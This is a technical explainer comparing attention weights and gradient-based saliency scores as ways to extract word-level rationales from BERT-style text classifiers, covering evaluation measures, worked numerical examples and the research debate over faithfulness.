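# Attention weights and gradient saliency as ways to extract rationales from BERT-style models

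## Rationales and how they are judged

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, and a rationale is the part of the writing that supports the label. For example, a classifier might label the sentence "The algorithm descripted in the previous sections has several advantages" as "needs editing". Most readers would point to "descripted", which a copy editor changed to "described", but the classifier may have reached the right label by relying on another word. It returns only a label and a probability, which don't show which word it used. Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, built a test from thousands of corrections like the change from "descripted" to "described".

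Two ways to recover the word need little extra computation. One uses attention weights, which the model already computes for every prediction. The other uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Getting them takes one further calculation, of the kind used to train the network.

### How a BERT-style classifier reads a sentence

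*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a language model from Google whose design later models adapted. The model first splits the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "descripted" might become "descript" and "ed". The model then looks up an embedding for each piece, a list of numbers learned in training (768 in the smaller version, BERT-base), and adds embeddings for the piece's position and the text segment it belongs to. Every input begins with an artificial token, [CLS], short for classification.

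The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base. Each layer computes a new vector for every token by mixing the vectors from the layer below in attention heads, of which BERT-base has 12 per layer. For each token, a head gives every token in the input a positive weight. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' vectors after a learned transformation. One sentence therefore yields 144 tables of attention weights. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "descripted" also carries information about its neighbours, which makes it harder to interpret a weight on that vector as a weight on the word.

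Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict word pieces from their context: Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the pieces at random as targets and hid most of them. A side task was to decide whether one passage really followed another. In fine-tuning, the user adds a single classification layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. If $C$ is the final vector at [CLS] and $W$ the weights of the new layer, the probabilities of the labels are

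$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top}).$$

The classification layer takes only $C$ as input. Information about "descripted" must therefore reach the [CLS] position to affect the label, which is the usual reason for reading the attention weights from [CLS] to the other tokens.

"BERT-style" models keep this plan but change some of the parts. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture but trained for longer on about ten times as much text, dropped the passage-order task, and switched to a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces built from bytes. *SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) pre-trained the same architecture on 1.14 million scientific papers. Its new vocabulary shares only 42% of its pieces with BERT's, so the two models can split the same word in different places. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed how attention weights are computed, though each weight is still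 a share of one. It gives each token separate vectors for its content and relative position, and computes each weight from three terms: content with content, content with position, and position with content.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A human rationale is the set of words that a person marked, or corrected, as the reason for a label. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven datasets with human rationales into a benchmark, and their measures are now widely used in this field. A model's rationale can be good in two different senses. Plausibility is how well it agrees with human rationales or human judgement. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) referred to the model's "true reasoning process", while in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria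 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) ask only that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour on a particular input.

A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose the training papers that mention "previous sections" happened to need a lot of editing, so the classifier learned to label sentences by that phrase alone. An extraction method that returns "descripted" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while one that returns "previous sections" would be faithful, though no editor would accept the phrase as a reason. The faithful rationale is the useful one for a developer because it exposes the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation shows what the prediction was based on. They argue that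 a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst outcome in that case.

Agreement with people therefore can't test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already understood the model, they would not need the explanation, and that human labels describe what a model should do, which is no help when the model is wrong. Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system made its predictions.

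They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is a simplification, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### From word scores to a rationale

Attention and gradients both give a score for every token, so getting a rationale in the strict sense, a subset of the words, takes another step. Researchers usually first add up the scores of each word's tokens. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) then keep either the $k$ words with the highest scores, wherever they appear, or the unbroken span of $k$ words with the highest total.

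The rules can give different answers. Consider the five-word sentence "Thier method recieves noisy data", in which an editor would correct "Thier" and "recieves", and suppose some method gives it these (invented) scores:

| Word | Thier | method | recieves | noisy | data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With $k = 3$, the top words are "recieves", "noisy" and "Thier", which include both errors. The best span of three, "method recieves noisy", totals 0.75 but misses "Thier". Spans are easier to read and suit datasets where people marked whole phrases or sentences, but they do badly when the evidence is scattered. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This is convenient, but a text with one marked word then gets the same size rationale as a text with twenty.

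### Measures of agreement with people

Write $r$ for the words in the extracted rationale and $h$ for those in the human one. Precision is the share of $r$ that lies in $h$, recall is the share of $h$ that lies in $r$, and token F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|h|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Intersection over union divides the overlap by everything that either side selected:

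$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|r \cup h|}.$$

For the three top words above, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.80 and intersection over union is 0.67. The three-word span gets 0.40 and 0.25. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match when its intersection over union exceeds 0.5, so a span whose boundary is off by a word can still match. They then compute F1 over the matches. People don't agree perfectly on rationales. When members of the ERASER team marked a sample of texts again, their token F1 against the existing rationales was 0.87 on a fact-checking dataset and 0.65 on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. A model that scores 0.65 on CoS-E is therefore doing about as well as a second person.

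Two other measures work on the ranking of the words and avoid the choice of $k$. The first is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Start with the highest-scoring word and let the others in one at a time:

| Words let in | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| recieves | 1 | 1/2 |
| + noisy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| + Thier | 2/3 | 1 |
| + method | 1/2 | 1 |
| + data | 2/5 | 1 |

Recall rises twice, by a half each time, once at precision 1 and once at precision 2/3. The area is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = 0.83$. (Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.79, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing its figures with another's.)

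Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the human rationale in the model's ranking. With a single marked word the calculation is trivial: first place earns 1, second place 1/2, fourth place 1/4. A rationale of several words needs a correction, since two words cannot both come first. Stevens and Su find the highest-ranked human word, note its rank, strike it from the list and repeat. In the example "recieves" has rank 1. With it gone, "noisy" moves up to first place and "Thier" to second. The mean rank is $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$ and the reciprocal rank $1/1.5 = 0.67$. If the two misspellings had held the top two places, each would have counted as rank 1 and the sentence would have scored a perfect 1. Mean reciprocal rank is the average over the $N$ sentences of a test set, with $\bar{\rho}_i$ for the mean rank in sentence $i$:

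$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\bar{\rho}_i}.$$

### Measures of what the model used

Tests of faithfulness leave the human rationale out and change the input instead. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, let $x \setminus r$ be the text without the rationale, and let $m(r)_j$ be the probability when the model sees the rationale alone. DeYoung and colleagues define

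$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes much less confident in its prediction when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency means that the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction, so lower sufficiency scores are better, despite the name. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues also repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens and average the results, so that the scores depend less on one choice of $k$.

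The two measures can disagree, as the misspelled sentence shows. Suppose the classifier gives the label "needs editing" a probability of 0.95, and either misspelling alone is enough to trigger that label. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recieves | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
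| noisy | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Thier, recieves | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Sufficiency ranks "recieves" far ahead of "noisy". Comprehensiveness ranks "noisy" ahead, because the other misspelling still supports the prediction when "recieves" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that the choice between them must be justified by the purpose at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg trace deletion tests to what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Two misspellings that can substitute for each other violate the assumption of independence. Deleting words may also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop in probability may come from the oddity of the input.

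### Why a score needs a baseline

None of these scores means much without a random baseline. If people marked most of a text, a method that picks words at random will often pick a marked one. At any cut-off, the expected precision of a random ordering equals the share of words that are marked. The AUPRC of random scores is close to that share in a long text but higher in a short one. With two marked words out of five, it averages 0.59 over all possible orderings, which makes the 0.83 above less impressive. Reciprocal rank has the same weakness, since a random ordering of a five-word sentence with one marked word scores 0.46 on average.

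ERASER's datasets show how far this can go. In its reports of clinical trials the annotators marked about 1.3% of the text, and random scores reach an AUPRC of 0.014. On CoS-E random scores reach 0.594. Attention reaches 0.606 there, a figure that would pass for strong agreement if nobody had run the random baseline. (Annotators marked only about 27% of the CoS-E tokens, so coverage alone does not account for so high a floor.)

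Deletion tests also need a reference point. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that rationales marked by people can score as unfaithful to the model, and attributes part of the problem to the measures. Some classifiers default to one class when they see no evidence. If that class is "no attack", an empty rationale can look highly sufficient for texts with that label, because the model predicts "no attack" from an empty input anyway. The paper therefore measures how much the prediction changes between the full text and an empty one, and rescales the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores against that difference.

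### The dispute over attention

The objections to using attention weights as rationales are well known, though attention once seemed to need no test of this kind because the model itself computes a weight for each token. Jain and colleagues call it misleading to display the weights as a heat map over the words, because the weights apply to vectors that already contain an unknown mixture of the whole input. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that most people who use attention as an explanation want to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction. They see no compelling reason to prefer attention for that purpose over saliency methods, which include gradients.

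But Stevens and Su found that attention from [CLS] picked out the editors' corrections better than gradient scores did. DeYoung and colleagues got a split result with an attention layer stacked on top of BERT. On four of the five datasets where they used BERT, attention had a higher AUPRC than gradients, meaning it agreed better with human rationales. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness on all five, meaning that removing the words they selected reduced the model's confidence in its prediction more.

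## How attention and gradients score words

"Attention" and "gradients" each cover several scores, and two scores from the same family can rank the same words differently. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), Vafa, Blei and colleagues tested three of each on GPT-2, which predicts text one token at a time. For 107 story passages, people had marked the words a reader needs to guess the last word. Of the six scores, attention averaged over every layer and head agreed best with those choices (a token F1 of 0.28), while attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers, agreed worst (0.19). The gradient scores fell in between, at 0.21 or 0.22, so whether attention beat gradients depended on how the attention score was computed.

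### Attention weights

Each head turns the current vector of every token into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, with 64 numbers each in BERT-base. For the query $q$ at [CLS] and the key $k_j$ of token $j$, the head computes a relevance score $s_j$ and then an attention weight $\alpha_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The formula on the right is the softmax. The head then returns $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, the average of the values $v_j$ with these weights. Adding the same number to every $s_j$ leaves the weights unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between relevance scores. And because the weights add up to one, a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it.

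Every head in every layer produces such a row of [CLS] attention, and a word score needs a rule for combining them. Stevens and Su take the final layer and add up the weights over the heads $h$ and over the word pieces $j$ that make up a word $w$:

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \sum_{j \in w} \sum_{h=1}^{12} \alpha_j^{(h)}.$$

Jain and colleagues use the second-to-last layer, average the weights over heads, and leave out special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP], which marks the end of a text segment. Summing over heads gives the same ranking as averaging. Taking each token's largest weight in any head can give a different ranking, because a single head that concentrates on a token is then enough to rank it first. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) study both averaging and taking the largest weight, and warn that the two can lead to very different explanations.

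Attention weights are commonly taken from the final layer. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) does this, following earlier work on similar models. The final layer is closest to the output, but its weights show only the last of 12 opportunities for information to reach [CLS]. Each layer adds the result of its attention to the existing vector (a skip connection), so information added to [CLS] in layer 5 can reach the classifier without appearing in the weights of layer 12.

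Summing attention weights over word pieces can raise the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. If [CLS] gave every piece the same weight, a word in three pieces would score three times as high as an unsplit word. Because the tokenizer often splits misspellings, summing may somewhat improve attention's results in a test on spelling errors.

### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, account for the skip connection by assuming that half of each token's new vector comes from its old one. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ the identity matrix, the rollout through $L$ layers is

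$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

The row of $R$ for [CLS] holds the word scores. Each entry adds up all the paths from an input token to [CLS], as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) spells out for two layers. Here is a two-layer case with invented weights:

| Attention from | to [CLS] | to "recieves" | to "data" |
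|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] in layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| [CLS] in layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "recieves" in layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "data" in layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, [CLS] attends three times as much to "data" as to "recieves". In layer 1, however, "data" attends mostly to "recieves". With the skip connection, the layer-2 row for [CLS] becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying it by the adjusted layer-1 table gives (0.56, 0.24, 0.20), so "recieves" now scores higher than "data".

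Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout correlated better than raw attention with input gradients and with scores from blanking out words. They reported the same for attention flow, a slower method that treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that these tests used no benchmark independent of the BERT network and compared the methods only with raw attention. The formula also has weaknesses. The half-and-half split is an assumption, and because $R$ contains only attention weights, a sentence gets the same rollout scores whichever label one wants to explain.

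### Gradient scores

Let $x_j$ be the input embedding of token $j$ and $f$ the classifier's score for the chosen label before the softmax turns it into a probability. The gradient $\nabla_{x_j} f$ has one number for each of the 768 components of $x_j$, namely the rate at which $f$ changes when that component changes. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients of all tokens together. (With two labels, taking the gradient of the probability $p$ instead multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so the ranking within a sentence stays the same.)

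The gradient norm is the length of this vector,

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_j} f \rVert_2 .$$

The L2 norm of the gradient with respect to a word's embedding is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. Lopardo and colleagues list two related scores, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components and the average of the components.

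Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$\nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j .$$

If $f$ were a weighted sum of the embeddings' components, this score would be exactly token $j$'s contribution. For a nonlinear function like BERT, it is an approximation. A positive score means the token supports the label, and a negative score means it counts against it. Stevens and Su rank words by the signed score and also by its magnitude. Ranking by magnitude treats strong evidence for and against the label as equally important. When a word is split into several pieces, it matters whether one adds the scores or takes their magnitudes first. Scores of 0.3 and −0.3 cancel if one adds them first, but give 0.6 if one takes magnitudes first. Attention weights cannot cancel because they are never negative.

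Integrated gradients deal with a problem that both scores share, called saturation. Take again a sentence in which either of two misspellings is enough for the label, and let $f = \min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the respective misspelling is present. With both present, a small change in either leaves $f$ at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, although the misspellings are the entire reason for the label. Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $b$, move to the real input $x$ in $m$ equal steps, and average the gradients on the way:

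$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_j} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right).$$

As the input moves from no misspellings to two, $f$ rises for the first half of the path and stays flat for the second. The average gradient is one half for each misspelling, so each gets a score of 0.5. With enough steps, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. Bastings and Filippova mention an all-zeros vector and a row of [MASK] tokens (the placeholder from pre-training) as possible baselines. The method needs a backward pass for each step, and Joshi and colleagues chose gradient × input for their experiments because it needs only one.

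Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Gradient × input and integrated gradients measure saliency, which is how much the word in the input affected the prediction. A model can be very sensitive to changes in a word that contributes little to its prediction.

### One attention head worked through

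A classifier with a single head is small enough to compare the scores exactly. Let its output be

$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the softmax of the relevance scores and $u_j$ is what the value of word $j$ adds to the output per unit of attention. A positive $f$ means "needs editing". Suppose that both quantities are linear in the embedding, $s_j = a \cdot x_j$ and $u_j = c \cdot x_j$, with fixed vectors $a$ and $c$.

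A word can now affect the output in two ways. Raising $u_j$ by a small amount raises $f$ by $\alpha_j$ times that amount. Raising $s_j$ increases the word's own weight at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ and reduces the weight of every other word $k$ at the rate $\alpha_j \alpha_k$, which changes $f$ at the rate

$$\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)u_j - \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_j \alpha_k u_k = \alpha_j (u_j - f).$$

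The gradient at the embedding combines the two effects, and its dot product with $x_j$ gives the score:

$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \alpha_j c + \alpha_j (u_j - f)\, a, \qquad \nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j = \alpha_j u_j + \alpha_j (u_j - f)\, s_j .$$

Attention scores word $j$ by its weight $\alpha_j$ alone. Gradient × input multiplies $\alpha_j$ by what the word contributes to the output, and adds a term for the weight the word takes away from the other words.

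Suppose the text is "It recieves data", without special tokens, and let the relevance scores be $s = (\ln 6, \ln 3, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2, -1)$. The exponentials of the relevance scores are 6, 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $f = 0 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$.

| | It | recieves | data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | −0.54 | 1.09 | −0.10 |
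| Output after deleting the word | 1.25 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Fall in output | −0.75 | 0.64 | −0.17 |

Attention ranks "It" first, although the word adds nothing directly to the output. The last two rows come from deleting each word in turn and recomputing the softmax over the other two. Deleting "recieves" makes the output negative and changes the label. Deleting "It" more than doubles the output, because much of its weight moves to "recieves". Ranking the words by how far the output falls gives "recieves", "data", "It", the same order as signed gradient × input.

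Attention ranks the three words correctly by how much deleting each one changes the output. Deleting "It" has the largest effect, a change of 0.75. But the attention weights make "It" look like the main support for the label "needs editing", when it actually counts against that label. They would therefore mislead someone who wants a rationale for the label, but not someone who only wants to know which word has the most influence.

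Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient for a fuller version of this model, with $K$ heads, position embeddings and a linear output layer $W_\ell$. For one head with key and value matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, their result is

$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \alpha_j W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_j}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Big( v_j - \sum_k \alpha_k v_k \Big) W_k^\top q ,$$

and the full gradient averages this over the heads. The terms are the same two as above, since $W_\ell v_j$ is $u_j$. Both are proportional to $\alpha_j$, which explains why attention and gradients often correlate at all. The gradient, however, also carries the output layer, and that layer can turn a large attention weight into a negative score or into none. In their example from a sentiment classifier, every score picked out "questionable" as highly significant, but attention alone ranked "popular" highest. Only gradient × input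 and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for texts with words removed, marked any word as counting against the prediction.

Their analysis covers a single layer without skip connections or further non-linear steps, and they warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models. The simple form may still be informative. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) introduces SLALOM, which describes a model's output with two numbers per token, a value and an importance, much like $u$ and $s$ here. On a synthetic dataset, SLALOM matched the outputs of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 better than an additive model with 15 times as many parameters. Matching outputs on artificial sequences does not show that any particular head inside BERT works like the one above.

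### The zero point of gradient × input

The agreement between gradient × input and deletion in the table is partly luck. Gradient × input depends on each relevance score $s_j$ itself, whereas the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Shifting every embedding by the same vector, chosen so that each $s_j$ falls by 3 and each $u_j$ stays the same, doesn't change the attention weights, the output, the gradients or the results of deleting words. But it changes gradient × input by $-3\alpha_j(u_j - f)$ for each word, giving (0.36, −0.26, 0.35). "Recieves" drops from first place to last, and its negative score now marks it as evidence against "needs editing". The total doesn't reveal this change, because the three differences cancel and it remains 0.46.

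By contrast, the deletion results have no such dependence. A little algebra gives the fall in output as

$$f - f_{\text{without } j} = \frac{\alpha_j (u_j - f)}{1 - \alpha_j},$$

which contains no $s_j$ outside the softmax.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used images of handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. They trained a network on pixels coded from 0 to 1. Then they made a copy for pixels coded from −1 to 0 and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same outputs and gradients for every image, yet gradient × input produced different heat maps. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same result for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

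The choice of zero comes up in practice even though a trained BERT has a single, fixed set of embeddings. BERT's input is the sum of word, position and segment embeddings. The gradient is the same for all three, but the dot product depends on which of them are counted as the input. In a single-sentence text every token has the same segment embedding, so including it adds the same vector to every token's input.

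Using the whole sum does not solve the problem. BERT passes the sum straight through LayerNorm, a step that centres a vector and divides it by its spread. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so $f$ does not change along the direction of the vector itself, and the dot product with the gradient is practically zero for every token. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, describe this collapse for LayerNorm in general. They show that the total gradient × input below the step is the total above it multiplied by

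$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A usable score therefore needs the word embedding alone, or the vector after LayerNorm, and the two need not agree.

The gradient norm avoids the issue because it never multiplies by the embedding, but it discards the sign. If each word's embedding is just the pair $(s_j, u_j)$, the gradient is $(\alpha_j(u_j - f), \alpha_j)$, and the norms are 0.67, 0.54 and 0.18 both before and after the shift. The norm ranks "It" first, as attention does.

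Integrated gradients replace the zero vector with an explicit baseline, and their stability depends on what happens to that baseline. The table shows the scores for "It", "recieves" and "data", in that order:

| Score | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.67, 0.54, 0.18 | 0.67, 0.54, 0.18 |
| Gradient × input | −0.54, 1.09, −0.10 | 0.36, −0.26, 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline fixed at zero | −0.22, 0.93, −0.20 | 0.15, 0.19, 0.16 |
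| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the words | −0.22, 0.93, −0.20 | −0.22, 0.93, −0.20 |

With a fixed zero baseline, "recieves" still ranks first, but its lead nearly vanishes. If the baseline shifts with the words, as the embedding of [MASK] would, the difference $x_j - b_j$ stays the same and so do the scores. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with images of digits. The maps stayed identical with an all-black baseline, which shifted with the images, but not with a zero baseline. The black baseline failed too when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. They also say that a bad baseline is harder to notice in text than in an image, where a person can look at the heat map. A [MASK] baseline measures what the words add compared with a sentence of blanks. The user has to decide whether that is the right comparison, and another baseline can give a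 different ranking.

### What the attention weights leave out

In the one-head model, a word with $u_j = 0$ can hold most of the attention and add nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found much the same in BERT itself. They write the output of a head at token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, g(x_j), \qquad g(x) = (x W^V + b^V) W^O,$$

where $g(x_j)$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies after the value and output transformations ($x_j$ here is the token's current vector in that layer). A large weight on a very short vector moves the sum very little, so they measure the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, g(x_j) \rVert$, in place of the weight.

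Kobayashi and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops received large attention weights but contributed little when measured by the length of the product of weight and vector. For these tokens, weight and vector length were negatively correlated, with rank correlations of −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops. They take this as support for the idea that attention to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing. Frequent words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for frequency rank and attention weight.

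Leaving special tokens and punctuation out of the ranking should remove the worst cases, though frequent words would still score too high. For all other tokens, the correlation between weight and length was only −0.06, and within a head the lengths typically vary by about 22% around their average. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, so these figures may differ in a classifier. The norm can also mislead, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output, and because the norm has no sign. For the three-word text, the sizes of $\alpha_j u_j$ are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, which rightly puts "recieves" first but doesn't show that "data" counts against the label.

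### Whether the weights are unique

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The weights in the one-head model are not identifiable, since (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) also gives an output of 0.5 and would rank "recieves" first. Adding any multiple of (−3, 1, 2) to the weights changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights.

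The same happens in BERT when a text has many tokens. The value vectors in a head have 64 components, so with $n$ tokens there are at least $n - 64 - 1$ independent ways to change a row of weights without changing the head's output, or 63 for a text of 128 tokens. The softmax makes every weight positive, so small changes of this kind still give a valid set of weights. Brunner and colleagues conclude that infinitely many sets of weights lead to the same prediction.

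They propose removing the part of the attention that has no effect. If the rows of $T$ are the vectors that the tokens supply, effective attention is $A$ minus its projection onto the directions that $T$ maps to zero. For the three-word text, that leaves (0, 0.2, −0.1), so "it" loses all its attention and "data" gets a negative weight. (With only one output number, effective attention has the same proportions as $u$. A real head has more output numbers, so its effective attention is less constrained.) In BERT, raw attention peaks on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation between layers 10 and 12, but effective attention has neither peak. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared the two on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and also found effective attention less tied to [SEP]. They recommend it for studying a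 transformer's behaviour.

Non-uniqueness is a problem for long documents but can't explain much about single sentences. Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention coincide for texts of up to 64 tokens, and single sentences like those in Stevens and Su's test are usually shorter than that. In the datasets that Jain and colleagues used, film-review sentences average 17 words and news items 30, while trial abstracts average 349 and full film reviews 728.

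For a given model and text, the forward pass computes one set of attention weights. Those weights are real even though others would have produced the same output, but some of the differences among them had no effect on that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a related point in the earlier debate, as Lopardo and colleagues recount. They objected to experiments that swapped in new weights without retraining the rest of the model, and asked for alternatives that a trained model could produce.

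Other replies try to repair the weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end, so that the weights stay unique for longer inputs. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention is no longer a set of shares that add up to one, and offers another projection, "efficient attention", that keeps the shares and restores uniqueness. Neither change addresses what happens to a word before it reaches the layer whose weights are read.

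### How far a vector still stands for its word

Brunner and colleagues also measured the mixing that Jain and colleagues warned about. For each hidden vector in BERT, they computed the gradient norm with respect to every input token and took each token's share of the total. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6, and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor to 30% of the vectors.

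But the same paper also found that the final-layer vectors keep enough of their words to identify them, even though most of their content comes from elsewhere. A learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest match among the sentence's tokens, recovered the right input token from 93% of these vectors. The added context was mostly local, with the nearest neighbours contributing most at every depth. If so, a misplaced weight should often fall close to the word that mattered, which does less harm to a rationale of whole phrases than to one of single words. Brunner and colleagues leave open how strong mixing and easy recovery fit together. They also measure mixing with gradient norms, so anyone who rejects gradients as a guide to importance can't rely heavily on the mixing percentages.

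### The case for gradients and its limits

Bastings and Filippova prefer gradients to attention because the model's layers mix information between tokens. Gradients take in the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. The two researchers find it odd that others check attention against gradients instead of using the gradients directly. Convenience doesn't justify using attention either, because a gradient takes only one line of code.

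They limit their claim to model developers who want to know which words mattered for a prediction. They say attention may be useful for other users or goals, and cite a study in which attention trained on human rationales helped people finish a task faster. They don't endorse a particular gradient score, and they concede that a list of word scores explains a deep model only in a narrow sense because it can't show how words depend on one another. Most of the debate they review concerned older recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Random attention weights barely affected the performance of such networks on text classification, but uniform weights made a translation model much worse, so findings from one task may not carry over to another.

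Lopardo and colleagues side with Bastings and Filippova on the strength of their formulas. Their result for LIME supports the same conclusion. For long texts, the LIME score of a word is roughly proportional to

$$W_\ell \left( \alpha_j v_j - \alpha_j^{\text{unk}} v_j^{\text{unk}} \right),$$

the difference between what the word contributes and what a placeholder for an unknown word would contribute in its place. Like the gradient, and unlike attention, this takes the output layer into account. If $W_\ell v_j = 0$, the size of $\alpha_j$ no longer matters, apart from what the placeholder contributes.

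Ali and colleagues accept that attention is unreliable but don't think the plain gradient is the remedy. They start from the principle of conservation, which says that the words' scores should add up to the output. Gradient × input violates this principle inside an attention head whenever relevance scores and token vectors vary together, which they almost always do because the relevance scores are computed from the vectors. In the three-word text, the words' scores add up to 0.46 instead of the output of 0.5, and the difference of −0.04 is exactly the covariance of $s$ and $u$ under the attention weights. In a deep model, such differences can make some heads count for too much and others for too little.

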